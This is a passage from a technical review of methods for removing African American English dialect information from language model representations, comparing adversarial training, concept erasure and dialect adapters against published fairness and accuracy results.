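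Dialect data are less likely to meet the other assumptions. Both proofs require the groups to have the same true base rate, and nobody knows whether AAE tweets and other tweets do. The relabelling experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that part of the gap comes from annotators, but not how large a part. The assumption that mislabelling is random is even less realistic. In the emotion study by Dorn and colleagues, out-group annotators' judgements correlated with profanity-based features of AAE, so their mistakes probably cluster on particular words. A classifier can learn those words, which makes the second row of the table a real possibility.

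### How matched distributions can pair the wrong texts

Matching distributions can ruin a classifier's accuracy even when the labels are correct and the base rates are equal. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Domain adaptation means training a model on one kind of data so that it works on another, and the example can easily be adapted to dialects.

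In one example, a model represents each text by one number. Standard texts are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are toxic. Dialect texts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are toxic. A rule that flags every text between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either group.

Adding 1 to every standard text and subtracting 1 from every dialect text aligns the groups. Both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no critic can tell them apart. But the toxic standard texts are now above 0.5 and the toxic dialect texts are below it. At 0.3, for example, a standard text is harmless and a dialect text is toxic, but the classifier has to treat them alike. The same conflict occurs at every point, so any classifier's error rates on the two groups sum to 100%, and one that is perfect on standard text is wrong about every dialect text.

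The base rate is 50% in both groups, so Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error is zero here and does not reveal the failure. A developer would also miss it if they checked only that the critic could not identify the dialect and that accuracy on standard text was perfect.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen if three quantities are all small, because the error on dialect text is at most their sum: the error on standard text, the distance between the two distributions, and the difference between the two groups' correct labelling rules once the texts are aligned. Ordinary training reduces the first and adversarial training reduces the second, but measuring the third requires labelled dialect text. Developers who have such text can train on it, so that the task objective penalises mismatches like the one in the example.

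If two groups have the same distribution of representations, and each representation has the same correct label in both groups, then the groups must have the same base rate. When base rates differ, perfect matching therefore means that some representations have different correct labels in the two groups. With base rates of 71% and 30%, these representations cover at least 41% of the texts.

Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they trained networks to read handwritten and photographed digits. They used labels from one collection and adversarially aligned its representations with those of another, which had a different mix of digits. Accuracy on the second collection rose quickly for fewer than ten training rounds and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the first kept improving. The experiment didn't test dialects, but a developer who keeps training the critic could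 see the same pattern.

### What parallel pairs change

Matching parallel pairs gives each dialect sentence the same representation as its own translation, so the mismatch in the example cannot occur for any pair in the training data.

It also avoids Zhao and Gordon's bound if both sentences in each pair deserve the same label. If 300 of 1,000 standard tweets are toxic, so are 300 of their translations, so the base rates are equal and the bound is zero. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, prove the corresponding result for translation. In general, a shared representation of two source languages forces translation errors whenever the correct translations have different distributions. Their bound falls to zero if the sentences in each pair have the same meaning and each language has exactly one sentence for each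 meaning.

People in different groups write about different things, so matching the representations of paired AAE and standard messages does not make the groups' ordinary writing indistinguishable. Suppose that 71% of AAE messages and 30% of standard messages on some platform are complaints, and that a model represents every complaint identically and every other message identically. The representations of a pair then carry no trace of dialect, but a probe that predicts "AAE" for complaints and "standard" for the rest is correct 70.5% of the time on an even mix. A probe's success on naturally occurring text is therefore weak evidence that a model still encodes grammar, and reducing this probe's accuracy to 50% would require distorting how the model represents content.

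Real dialect data only partly meet the conditions of the translation theorem. Spelling variants break the one-sentence rule, but harmlessly. The problem comes from sentences without an exact counterpart, and it takes two forms.

If the training pairs match a dialect sentence with an inexact counterpart, such as "She be late" with "She is late", alignment merges texts with different meanings. When two sentences share a representation but need different answers, any classifier that uses it gets at least one of them wrong. If 10% of pairs need different answers, the error rates on the two dialects sum to at least 10 percentage points. In content moderation, these can include pairs that match in literal meaning but differ in tone.

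If developers instead leave out sentences that have no counterpart, the theorem does not determine what happens to them. The model may preserve them or move them next to something unrelated. Testing on parallel pairs will not show which happens, because the test set leaves out the same sentences.

Zhao, Hu and Risteski suggest getting around the general bound by giving the part of the model that produces the answer both the original sentence and the shared representation. The model can then use the shared representation for what the varieties have in common and the original words for their differences. But this removes the guarantee of parity, because information about dialect can reach the output again.

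### Why no representation is fair on all data

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that aligning a model once for others to build on, as developers often hope to do, can't guarantee fairness on all future data.

Their argument for demographic parity applies to any classifier that flags some texts and not others. Such a classifier must flag some texts from one group and not flag some texts from the other. If the first group posts only texts of the flagged kind on a forum, and the second posts only texts of the unflagged kind, the classifier flags everything from the first group and nothing from the second. The only representation that prevents this makes all texts identical and is therefore useless.

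The same thing happens to a smaller degree on real forums. Suppose that in the training data, 20% of each group's posts contain something a model represents as an insult. On a sports forum where AAE speakers banter more, the figures might be 40% for AAE speakers and 20% for the other group, and a classifier that flags insults would then flag AAE speakers twice as often. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the data distribution and it stays fixed. Dialect data probably don't meet that condition. Annotators labelled 71% of the AAE tweets in one toxicity test set as toxic but 97% in another, so even two collections from the same website can differ greatly. TwitterAAE contains casual tweets from 2013, so an adversary trained on it offers no guarantee for job applications or medical questions.

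Lechner and colleagues prove a second result for equalised odds, which requires both false positive rates and miss rates to be equal across groups. Suppose two tasks use the same texts, such as detecting toxicity and detecting sports posts, and at least one of the labels is more common in one group. Then no representation can both allow perfect accuracy on the two tasks and ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for both. The perfect toxicity detector is one of those classifiers, so it would have to satisfy equalised odds when judged against the sports labels, and the perfect sports detector would have to do so against the toxicity labels. Both conditions can hold only if each label is equally common in the two groups.

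The result depends largely on the phrase "every classifier." Lechner and colleagues require protection even against users who want to discriminate, but a company that controls its own toxicity classifier can just test that one. The result matters more for a general-purpose language model, whose developer doesn't know what others will build on it.

Pair matching is more robust to changes in the data because it aligns individual sentences rather than whole populations. If "He late" and "He is late" have the same representation, a classifier that uses only that representation treats them alike on any forum, however often each group writes them. Flag rates can still differ between groups, and new sentence pairs are treated alike only if the model has learned the general correspondence between the dialects instead of memorising its training pairs.

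## Classifier experiments: hiding dialect from a model

Training brings two dialects' representations closer together but doesn't achieve the exact match described in the theory. In early experiments, adversarial training reduced the adversary's accuracy to chance, but the representations still contained a good deal of dialect information. Researchers then used adversaries to make toxicity classifiers flag harmless AAE less often, but the improvements were small and uneven. Newer methods remove more dialect information without an adversary, but they also lower the classifier's accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the sample of tweets.

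### Why the adversary's score misleads

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, started from TwitterAAE and kept tweets that the dataset's word-based model assigned to AAE or SAE with more than 80% confidence. To get sentiment labels without annotators, they chose tweets with happy or sad emojis, used the emoji as the label and deleted it from the text. The sample was split evenly by dialect and by sentiment, so random guessing would be 50% accurate on either.

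Their network had three parts. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, a classifier predicted sentiment from the vector, and an adversary predicted dialect from it. The adversary's errors produce a signal that would normally adjust the encoder to make dialect easier to predict. Elazar and Goldberg flipped the sign of that signal, a technique called gradient reversal, so that it adjusted the encoder to make dialect harder to predict.

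This appeared to work, because the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same design as the adversary on the same tweets. The probe identified the dialect 56.0% of the time. They repeated the experiment with a second task, predicting whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

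| Task | Adversary | Task accuracy | Probe's accuracy on dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | No | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| Sentiment | Yes | 64.7% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | No | 81.2% | 71.5% |
| Mention of a user | Yes | 81.5% | 63.1% |

The adversary removed some dialect information, and on the mention task it did so without hurting performance. But on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, a probe could still identify dialect from the sentiment model's vectors with 59.7% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Each point above chance allows a two-point difference in flag rates, so a classifier built on these vectors could flag one group about 19 points more often than the other.

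Surprised by the gap between adversary and probe, Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had merely memorised how to hide dialect in its training tweets. A probe reached 62.2% on those tweets too, which ruled this out. A likelier explanation is that the adversary's score measures only what one network can detect at one moment. The encoder only has to disturb the clues that the adversary currently relies on, and it changes again while the adversary adjusts to others. The adversary can therefore stay around 50% indefinitely even though many clues remain. A probe trained afterwards can learn to use them because the vectors no longer change. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that researchers should check it with a separate probe, preferably on new tweets.

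To see which dialect clues remained after adversarial training, they trained ten probes and looked at tweets that at least nine classified correctly. The AAE tweets included "Naw im cool", "Going over Bae house" and "She not texting or calling? Ok", so some clues from both spelling and grammar remained. The SAE tweets included "I want to be tan again" and "I wish I was still in Spain". Their grammar doesn't mark them as SAE, so the probes had probably picked up topics as well. The words that revealed the dialect also tended to be rare in the training data, so the encoder had few chances to learn to hide them.

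Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Enlarging the adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 did not reduce leakage on the sentiment task. Multiplying the adversary's weight by five left sentiment accuracy at 50%, too low to be useful. Using five adversaries at once worked best, lowering the probe's accuracy to 54.8% with sentiment accuracy at 63.8%, but with ten the network never learned the sentiment task.

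### An adversary in a toxicity classifier

Partial removal could still be worthwhile if it made a classifier flag fewer harmless AAE tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* tested this on two datasets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity, Founta (about 100,000 tweets) and Davidson (about 25,000). Neither had dialect labels, so the researchers added them with the word-based model behind TwitterAAE.

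Their network also had an encoder, a classifier and an adversary, but they trained it in two phases. Step 1 below is the first phase, and the other steps make up the second.

1. The encoder and the toxicity classifier train together, without the adversary, until they stop improving. The vectors now contain whatever helps to predict the toxicity labels, including dialect.
2. The adversary trains for two passes through the data to predict from the vectors whether a tweet is AAE.
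3. The encoder and the toxicity classifier train for two passes to predict toxicity while leaving the adversary undecided.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for ten rounds.

In step 3, training minimises a weighted sum:

loss = 0.05 × (error on the toxicity label) + 0.95 × (error of the adversary's output measured against 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means that the adversary assigns equal probability to AAE and other English. Training targets this value because an encoder rewarded simply for the adversary's mistakes could make the adversary confidently wrong, and anyone could then recover the dialect by reversing the adversary's answers.

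The weight of 0.05 puts nearly all the emphasis on hiding dialect. This may work because the classifier has already learned to detect toxicity in step 1. In the experiments, a large weight on toxicity led to overfitting and a sharp drop in accuracy on new tweets, while a weight near zero ruined accuracy even on the training tweets.

They measured false positives on AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless, and on 20,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, which they assumed were all harmless. That assumption is only roughly right. About 2% of the TwitterAAE tweets contained a word from a short list of hate terms, compared with about 20% in the toxicity datasets.

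| Training data | AAE test tweets | False "offensive" flags, before → after | False "hate" flags, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | 20.94% → 17.69% | 3.23% → 2.60% |
| Founta | TwitterAAE | 16.44% → 14.29% | 5.03% → 4.52% |
| Davidson | Davidson | 38.27% → 42.59% | 0.70% → 2.06% |
| Davidson | TwitterAAE | 23.68% → 24.34% | 0.28% → 0.83% |

With the Founta data, the adversary removed roughly one in six false "offensive" flags on AAE, and overall accuracy fell only from 81.18% to 80.27%. With the Davidson data, accuracy fell from 91.90% to 90.68% and every false positive rate rose.

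The researchers blame the Davidson test set for the rise in false flags. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, against 71% in Founta, which left only 49 harmless AAE tweets to measure. The rise from 38.27% to 42.59% is therefore only about two tweets, which means little. But a small test set can't explain why false flags also rose on the 20,000 TwitterAAE tweets, even if the rise in "offensive" flags was under one percentage point.

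The underlying problem may be the training labels. The Davidson classifier's training data contained hardly any AAE tweets that annotators had labelled harmless. Annotators had also labelled most of the other tweets toxic, so making AAE tweets resemble the others would not protect harmless AAE tweets from being flagged. In the Founta data, white-aligned tweets were labelled "normal" more often than AAE tweets, so the same change would tend to lower the flag rate on AAE.

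Longer training didn't bring further gains. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, but the toxicity classifier's accuracy collapsed after six passes on the Davidson data and eight on Founta. The researchers took this as a sign that they could not remove dialect completely without damaging toxicity detection. The base-rate bound also suggests this. Unstable training could also have contributed to the collapse, as it did when Elazar and Goldberg gave their adversary too much weight.

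The published results come from before the collapse, so the representations still contained dialect information. How much is unclear, because the researchers measured it with the adversary's own accuracy and reported no separate probe.

### Did the gap between groups close?

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* reports false positive rates only for AAE tweets. The rate fell from 20.94% to 17.69%, which narrows the gap between AAE and other tweets if the rate for other tweets stayed the same, but not if it fell by the same amount.

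In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) applied the same method to RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model, using Founta tweets, and measured both groups. In one training sample, AAE tweets carried toxic labels more often than white-aligned ones, as in the original data. For the other, they discarded white-aligned tweets until both groups had the same mix of labels.

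| Training sample | False "abusive" flags, AAE | False "abusive" flags, white-aligned | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label mix | 8.9% → 8.7% | 4.5% → 3.8% | 4.4 → 4.9 |
| Same label mix in both groups | 10.7% → 8.6% | 4.9% → 4.7% | 5.8 → 3.9 |

With the original mix, both rates fell and the gap grew slightly. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that the gap closed. Debiasing did seem to hide dialect from the adversary, since the dialect classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to below 35% in most runs, but it made almost no difference to who got flagged.

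The results for the matched sample look worse when the other toxic label is also counted. False "hateful" flags rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE tweets and from 2.3% to 5.8% for white-aligned tweets. Combined false flags for the two labels rose from 12.2% to 13.0% for AAE tweets and from 7.2% to 10.5% for white-aligned tweets. These sums are rough because they include cases where the classifier confused the two toxic labels. Still, they suggest that the overall gap halved, from 5.0 to 2.5 points, because the classifier got worse on white-aligned tweets, and that AAE speakers were no better off.

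Gradient reversal had a similar side effect in the matched sample. It lowered the rate of false "abusive" flags on AAE tweets from 10.7% to 8.6%, but raised it on white-aligned tweets from 4.9% to 5.9% and cut overall accuracy from 77.7% to 74.9%.

### Erasing dialect without an adversary

Later researchers replaced the adversary with a formula that measures how much two groups' representations differ, which avoids the instability of training networks against each other. These concept erasure methods usually transform the vectors a language model produces without changing the model itself.

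Many of these experiments use DIAL, a benchmark based on Elazar and Goldberg's tasks, in which tweets are labelled for dialect and for either sentiment or mentions. Papers often call the dialect label "race", but it comes from TwitterAAE's word-based model. A Black user's tweet in standard English will usually be labelled SAE, so a method can succeed on DIAL without hiding the user's race. The sentiment labels, which are based on emojis, are also imperfect. Elazar and Goldberg found many ambiguous tweets among their classifier's errors, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy." If the two groups use an emoji differently, the same label will also mean different things in each group.

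Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, erase dialect by density matching. Their method projects the vectors onto fewer dimensions and searches for the projection in which AAE and SAE tweets are distributed most similarly. It measures this by comparing how similar tweets are to others in their own group with how similar they are to tweets in the other group. If the distributions are identical, the two similarities are equal on average. A second version first removes the dialect differences that a linear classifier could detect.

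Saillenfest and Lemberger tested their method on vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and compared it with two older methods, FaRM and KRaM. The parity gap below is the difference between the shares of AAE and SAE tweets that a classifier labels happy. Saillenfest and Lemberger add the gaps for both labels, so the table shows half their figures.

| Method | Probe's accuracy on dialect | Sentiment accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
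|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.0% | 75.8% | 12.9 |
| Density matching, 15 dimensions | 56.8% | 67.4% | 1.1 |
| Same, after linear removal | 57.2% | 70.2% | 3.5 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 3.0 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 2.0 |

Density matching nearly equalised the classifier's outputs, but the older methods hid dialect better from this probe and kept more sentiment accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain that a projection can only discard dimensions, and because dialect is encoded in a more complicated way, the method has to discard many of them, along with much of the sentiment information. Keeping 75 dimensions held accuracy at 73.5% but left a parity gap of about six points.

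However, the probe scores may overstate how well the older methods remove dialect. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods with stronger probes on vectors from BERT, another pretrained language model. On DIAL's sentiment tweets, they could still detect dialect at 9 points above chance after applying the best earlier method, or 13 points if they had first fine-tuned BERT on the task.

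They also describe a case in which neural-network probes performed at chance while a support vector machine recovered the erased attribute about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks recovered it too. The information had been present in a form that those probes couldn't easily learn. Elazar and Goldberg's warning about adversaries therefore applies to any single probe, and Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among ten probes.

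### Obliviator and the effect of skewed samples

Obliviator, the method Akbari and colleagues introduced in that paper, minimises a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly, HSIC is high if tweets with similar vectors tend to share a dialect label, and with a suitable measure of similarity it is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. In each round, Obliviator first trains an encoder to lower the dependence on dialect while keeping the new vectors closely related to the originals. It then selects the features that carry the most original information without correlating with dialect, and passes them to the next round. A supervised variant also uses the sentiment labels to decide what to keep.

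Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets that were in AAE to see how the sample affects the performance lost by hiding dialect. In the 80% sample, AAE made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. They ran the unsupervised variant on DeepMoji vectors until the best probe identified the dialect only 55% of the time.

| AAE share of happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy, before → after | Parity gap in points, before → after |
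|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% → 74.5% | 10.8 → 2.4 |
| 60% | 75.6% → 69.6% | 22.7 → 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% → 62.8% | 31.1 → 6.5 |
| 80% | 72.4% → 57.8% | 37.5 → 6.7 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point on balanced data. In the 80% sample, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, leaving the classifier little better than chance. When most happy tweets are in AAE, sentiment helps predict dialect, so a method that removes everything predictive of dialect has to remove sentiment too.

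The base-rate bound makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable on such data. If AAE and SAE tweets are equally numerous, 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets are happy, so a classifier that satisfies parity can be at most 70% accurate. Obliviator's final accuracy was 12 points below that limit. When the probe's accuracy was still 65%, sentiment accuracy was 64.1% and the parity gap was only 2.0 points. Further erasure reduced the probe's accuracy to 55%, but sentiment accuracy fell by another six points and the parity gap widened.

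This matters for toxicity detection, where labels are usually skewed by dialect. If the skew comes from how researchers collected the tweets, erasing dialect on a balanced sample should avoid some of the damage. Iftimie and Zinn's adversary also reduced false "abusive" flags on AAE more when both groups had the same label mix. If the two groups really express something at different rates, balancing the sample doesn't remove the conflict in actual use.

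Akbari and colleagues got higher sentiment accuracy at any given level of unfairness with vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B than with vectors from BERT, an older and smaller model. They suggest that more capable models separate dialect from sentiment more cleanly. DeepSeek-LLM-7B is far behind current models, so reducing unfairness might sacrifice even less accuracy today, but they didn't test this.

### Equal outputs, unequal accuracy

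A classifier can have a small parity gap and still be more accurate on one dialect than the other. Readers can calculate the difference in accuracy from the published figures.

Let a be the difference between the dialects in the share of happy tweets that the classifier recognises, and b the same difference for sad tweets. If half of each dialect's tweets are happy:

- The accuracy gap is (a + b)/2.
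- The parity gap is (a − b)/2.
- The papers also report a recognition gap, the square root of (a² + b²)/2.

It follows that (accuracy gap)² = (recognition gap)² − (parity gap)². For Obliviator on balanced data, the recognition gap fell from 13.6 to 9.1 points and the parity gap from 10.8 to 2.4. The accuracy gap was therefore about 8.3 points before erasure and 8.8 after. After erasure, the classifier labeled AAE and SAE tweets happy at nearly the same rate, but it was still almost nine points less accurate on one dialect than the other.

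The same calculation for Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment gives an accuracy gap of 7.7 points before erasure, 6.3 with KRaM and 3.8 with density matching after linear removal. Density matching narrowed the gap, but average accuracy fell by 5.6 points. If the same dialect stayed ahead, the gap shrank because accuracy fell more on that dialect, from about 80% to 72%, than on the other, from about 72% to 68%.

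These estimates are approximate and don't show which dialect has the lower accuracy. But they show why parity is a poor substitute for checking whether accuracy on dialect text rises, which should be the first test of any method. On these tweets, erasure made the outputs more equal without noticeably improving accuracy on either dialect.

### Removing dialect and nothing else

Both KRaM and Obliviator can discard information that has nothing to do with dialect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tries to prevent this by requiring that the original vector be recoverable. An encoder compresses each vector into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code and the dialect label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain the dialect. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for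 dependence between code and dialect, measured with HSIC.

The reasoning behind this can be put in one equation. Call the original vector X, the code Z and the dialect C. If Z is independent of C, the information that Z carries about X is

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the vector when only the dialect is known, and the data determine it. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the code is also known. If the vector can be rebuilt perfectly, the second term is zero, so the code keeps as much information as any code without dialect can.

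Simai and colleagues compared the method with Obliviator on BERT vectors, using a version of DIAL in which 36.9% of the tweets are AAE. Three kinds of probe trained on the codes had accuracies between 62.4% and 64.1%, close to the 63.1% from always answering "SAE". At a parity gap of about 3 points, the method's sentiment accuracy was about 69%, compared with about 60% for unsupervised Obliviator and 67% for the supervised variant. Its small lead over the supervised variant is impressive because it used no sentiment labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, which probably makes all of these figures somewhat optimistic.

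They also ran a statistical test for leftover dependence on dialect that doesn't rely on probes. It compares the measured HSIC with its values after randomly shuffling the dialect labels. On the original BERT vectors, the test detected dialect in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. On the erased codes, it detected dialect in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000 and 10 of 20 samples of 5,000. About one sample in 20 would test positive by chance. Some dialect information therefore remains, but detecting it takes thousands of tweets.

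The theory assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of dialect. Real tweets violate this assumption, as the ones about tans and Spain suggest. Simai and colleagues explored such violations with artificial data in which one of three content variables depended on the attribute to be erased. As they strengthened the dependence, the attribute stayed hidden and the two unrelated variables stayed almost fully recoverable, but the third gradually disappeared. With real dialects, the content most at risk of erasure is therefore whatever one group expresses more often than the other.

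The decoder partly protects distinctions within AAE. If "She late" and "She be late" had the same code, the decoder could not rebuild two different vectors from it. Training therefore penalises merging them, whereas an adversary does not. But the protection is weak for rare forms because the penalty is averaged over all tweets.

It is less clear which SAE sentence ends up with the same code as "She be late". The method trains without parallel pairs, so the training data doesn't show that the right match is "She is usually late" and not "She is late". Simai and colleagues prove that counterparts get the same code if rebuilding and independence are perfect, each piece of content is equally common in both groups, and the frequencies allow only one way of matching content between the groups. If AAE speakers mention habits more often than SAE speakers do, the frequencies don't match and the guarantee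 no longer holds.

DIAL would not reveal such a mismatch. "She be late" and "She is late" are both complaints, so a sentiment classifier can label both correctly even if it treats the habit in the first as a single occasion. Detecting whether a tweet mentions another user doesn't depend on the difference either. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that careless erasure "may discard socially meaningful information", but neither they nor the other researchers tested for this loss. A suitable test would use pairs of AAE sentences that differ only in a form such as habitual "be", ask questions whose answers depend on that form, and compare a model's accuracy before and after erasure.

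## Adapter experiments: matching dialect sentences to standard ones

The tweet experiments trained classifiers without translations, so nothing in the training showed which standard sentence a dialect sentence corresponds to. TADA (Held et al., 2023) trains an adapter on pairs of matching dialect and standard sentences and adds an adversary. It was the first attempt to align English dialects explicitly, with one alignment for all tasks. On a common set of language tests, it closed about a third of the performance gap between AAE and SAE. But most of that gain came from one test of grammatical acceptability, and the adversary contributed almost nothing. Later researchers mostly kept the pairs and dropped the adversary.

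### How TADA works

Held and colleagues took 1,000 standard sentences from Word-in-Context, a dataset of varied example sentences written by lexicographers, and ran Multi-VALUE's rules on them to make a dialect version of each. They deliberately kept the set small, so that human translators could one day replace the rules. Training then works as follows:

1. The original language model represents the standard sentence. These vectors stay fixed throughout.
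2. The same model with an adapter inserted represents the dialect version. Only the adapter's weights can change.
3. A loss measures the straight-line distance between the two sentences' vectors.
4. A critic takes in the vectors of all the words in a sentence and gives the sentence a score. It trains to score standard sentences higher than dialect ones.
5. The adapter trains to shorten the distance in step 3 and to raise the critic's score for dialect sentences.

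The distance compares one vector per sentence, but dialects differ in individual words and their order. "She late" and "She is late" have different numbers of words, so there is no simple way to compare them word by word. Held and colleagues added the critic to pick up these finer differences.

If D is the critic's score, the two objectives are:

- The critic maximises D(standard) − D(dialect).
- The adapter minimises distance − D(dialect).

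The published formula for the critic reverses the difference, giving D(dialect) − D(standard). With those signs, the critic and the adapter would both be trained to raise D(dialect), so the training wouldn't be adversarial. This is presumably a misprint, since Held and colleagues describe the training as adversarial.

Keeping the standard sentences' vectors fixed prevents a trivial solution in which the model reduces every distance to zero by giving all sentences the same vector. Held and colleagues call the distance a "contrastive" loss, but it only pulls pairs together and doesn't push apart sentences that mean different things.

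To use TADA, a developer trains a second adapter for a task, such as detecting sentiment, using only standard text. Dialect text then passes through both adapters, and the task adapter receives vectors similar to those it was trained on. The same dialect adapter therefore works for every task, and it took about half an hour to train on a consumer graphics card.

The SAE scores in the experiments are the same with and without TADA, which implies that standard text bypassed the dialect adapter. A deployed system would have to detect which variety a user is writing in, or receive that information as input, so that it can switch the adapter on when needed.

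### How much of the gap closed

Held and colleagues tested TADA on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English tests. The tasks include judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the test sentences in four dialects and kept the original labels.

With task adapters trained on standard text, the language model RoBERTa averaged 83.5 on the SAE tests and 74.7 on the AAE tests. TADA raised the AAE score to 77.5, closing 32% of the gap. Adapters trained on each task's data after rules had converted it to AAE reached 80.8 and closed 69%, but they require new dialect data and training for every task.

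| Test dialect | Mean score, before → after TADA | Share of gap closed | Gain on CoLA | Average gain on the other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 74.7 → 77.5 | 32% | 15.4 | 0.75 |
| Indian English | 74.4 → 74.7 | 3% | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 → 76.7 | 6% | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Singaporean English | 70.9 → 74.8 | 31% | 20.7 | 1.2 |

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the labels, multiplied by 100, so zero is no better than guessing. RoBERTa scored 58.3 on the SAE version and only 14.1 on the AAE version. TADA raised the AAE score to 29.5. That increase adds 2.2 points to the mean over seven tasks, which is about three quarters of the total gain.

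On the other six tasks, TADA raised the average AAE score from 84.8 to 85.5, closing about a quarter of the 2.9-point gap with SAE (87.7). CoLA accounts for more than 70% of the overall 8.8-point gap between AAE and SAE, so an average figure for dialect bias on GLUE mostly reflects how a model judges grammar.

For Nigerian English, the whole gain came from CoLA, and scores on the other tasks fell slightly on average. For Indian English, scores rose slightly on most tasks but fell on CoLA. Held and colleagues also tried BERT, where TADA raised the AAE mean from 75.1 to 76.6, close to the 76.8 reached with task-specific adapters. Most of that improvement also came from CoLA.

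### What invariance means on a test of grammar

On most GLUE tasks, the right answer doesn't depend on the dialect. A film review is equally positive in AAE and SAE. CoLA is an exception because it tests grammaticality, and a sentence can be grammatical in one variety but not the other.

Ziems and colleagues give "She study linguistics" as an AAE version of "She studies linguistics". A model that judges grammar should accept the sentence as AAE and reject it as SAE, so it can't always be right without information about the dialect. With TADA, that information comes from the choice of adapter. When the AAE adapter is on, it should move the sentence's vector close to that of "She studies linguistics", and the task adapter accepts it. When the AAE adapter is off, the task adapter can reject the same sentence. The whole system therefore still depends on the dialect, even if the aligned vectors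 no longer reveal it.

However, an adapter can move sentences towards SAE without learning AAE grammar. "I coming over" is ungrammatical in both varieties. An adapter that has learned to compensate for missing forms of "be" might put that sentence close to "I am coming over", and the task adapter would then wrongly accept it.

The AAE version of CoLA can't settle whether this happens, because its labels come from the SAE originals. If an original sentence is ungrammatical in SAE but fine in AAE, its AAE version still has the label "ungrammatical". A rise from 14.1 to 29.5 means the model recovers the original sentence's label more often, but it is weaker evidence that the model can judge grammaticality in AAE.

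To check their rules, Ziems and colleagues asked AAE speakers in Atlanta to judge the "acceptability" of sentences. The speakers objected to that word because it recalled ignorant claims about "proper" English, so the researchers instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense".

### What the critic added

To find out which part of TADA did the work, Held and colleagues removed each loss in turn and tested the result on AAE.

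| Training | Mean | CoLA | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and critic | 77.5 | 29.5 | 91.9 |
| Distance only | 77.2 | 29.1 | 91.6 |
| Critic only | 32.6 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| No dialect adapter | 74.7 | 14.1 | 92.1 |

The critic improved the mean by 0.3 points. About half of that came from RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. RTE scores vary a lot between experiments, and Held and colleagues don't report repeated runs or a significance test, so the critic may have made no real difference. They also chose which version of each adapter to keep by its distance on 100 held-out pairs, a criterion that doesn't involve the critic.

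Training with the critic alone failed badly. Accuracy on the film reviews, which have two possible labels, was 50.9%, about what guessing would achieve. The CoLA score was exactly zero, which is what a model gets if it gives every sentence the same answer. Held and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, in which the adapter gives many different inputs nearly the same representation.

These scores could result from unstable training or from matching the two sets of sentences without matching individual translations, which can in theory ruin the meaning. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but replacing the critic with a more stable way to compare the sets would.

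### HyperLoRA and the Sinkhorn distance

Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, made that replacement. Their measure approximates the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into another.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with two dialect vectors at 2 and 5 and two standard vectors at 1 and 4. If we measure each move by the square of its length, moving 2 to 1 and 5 to 4 gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while moving 2 to 4 and 5 to 1 gives 4 + 16 = 20. The earth mover's distance is based on the plan with the smallest total, which here is the first.

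Finding the cheapest plan for thousands of vectors is slow, so Xiao and colleagues used a faster approximation called the Sinkhorn divergence:

S(A, B) = W(A, B) − ½W(A, A) − ½W(B, B)

W approximates the earth mover's distance and is quick to compute. It isn't zero even when a set is compared with itself, so the last two terms correct for this. The formula needs no second network, which avoids the instability that can arise when two networks are trained against each other.

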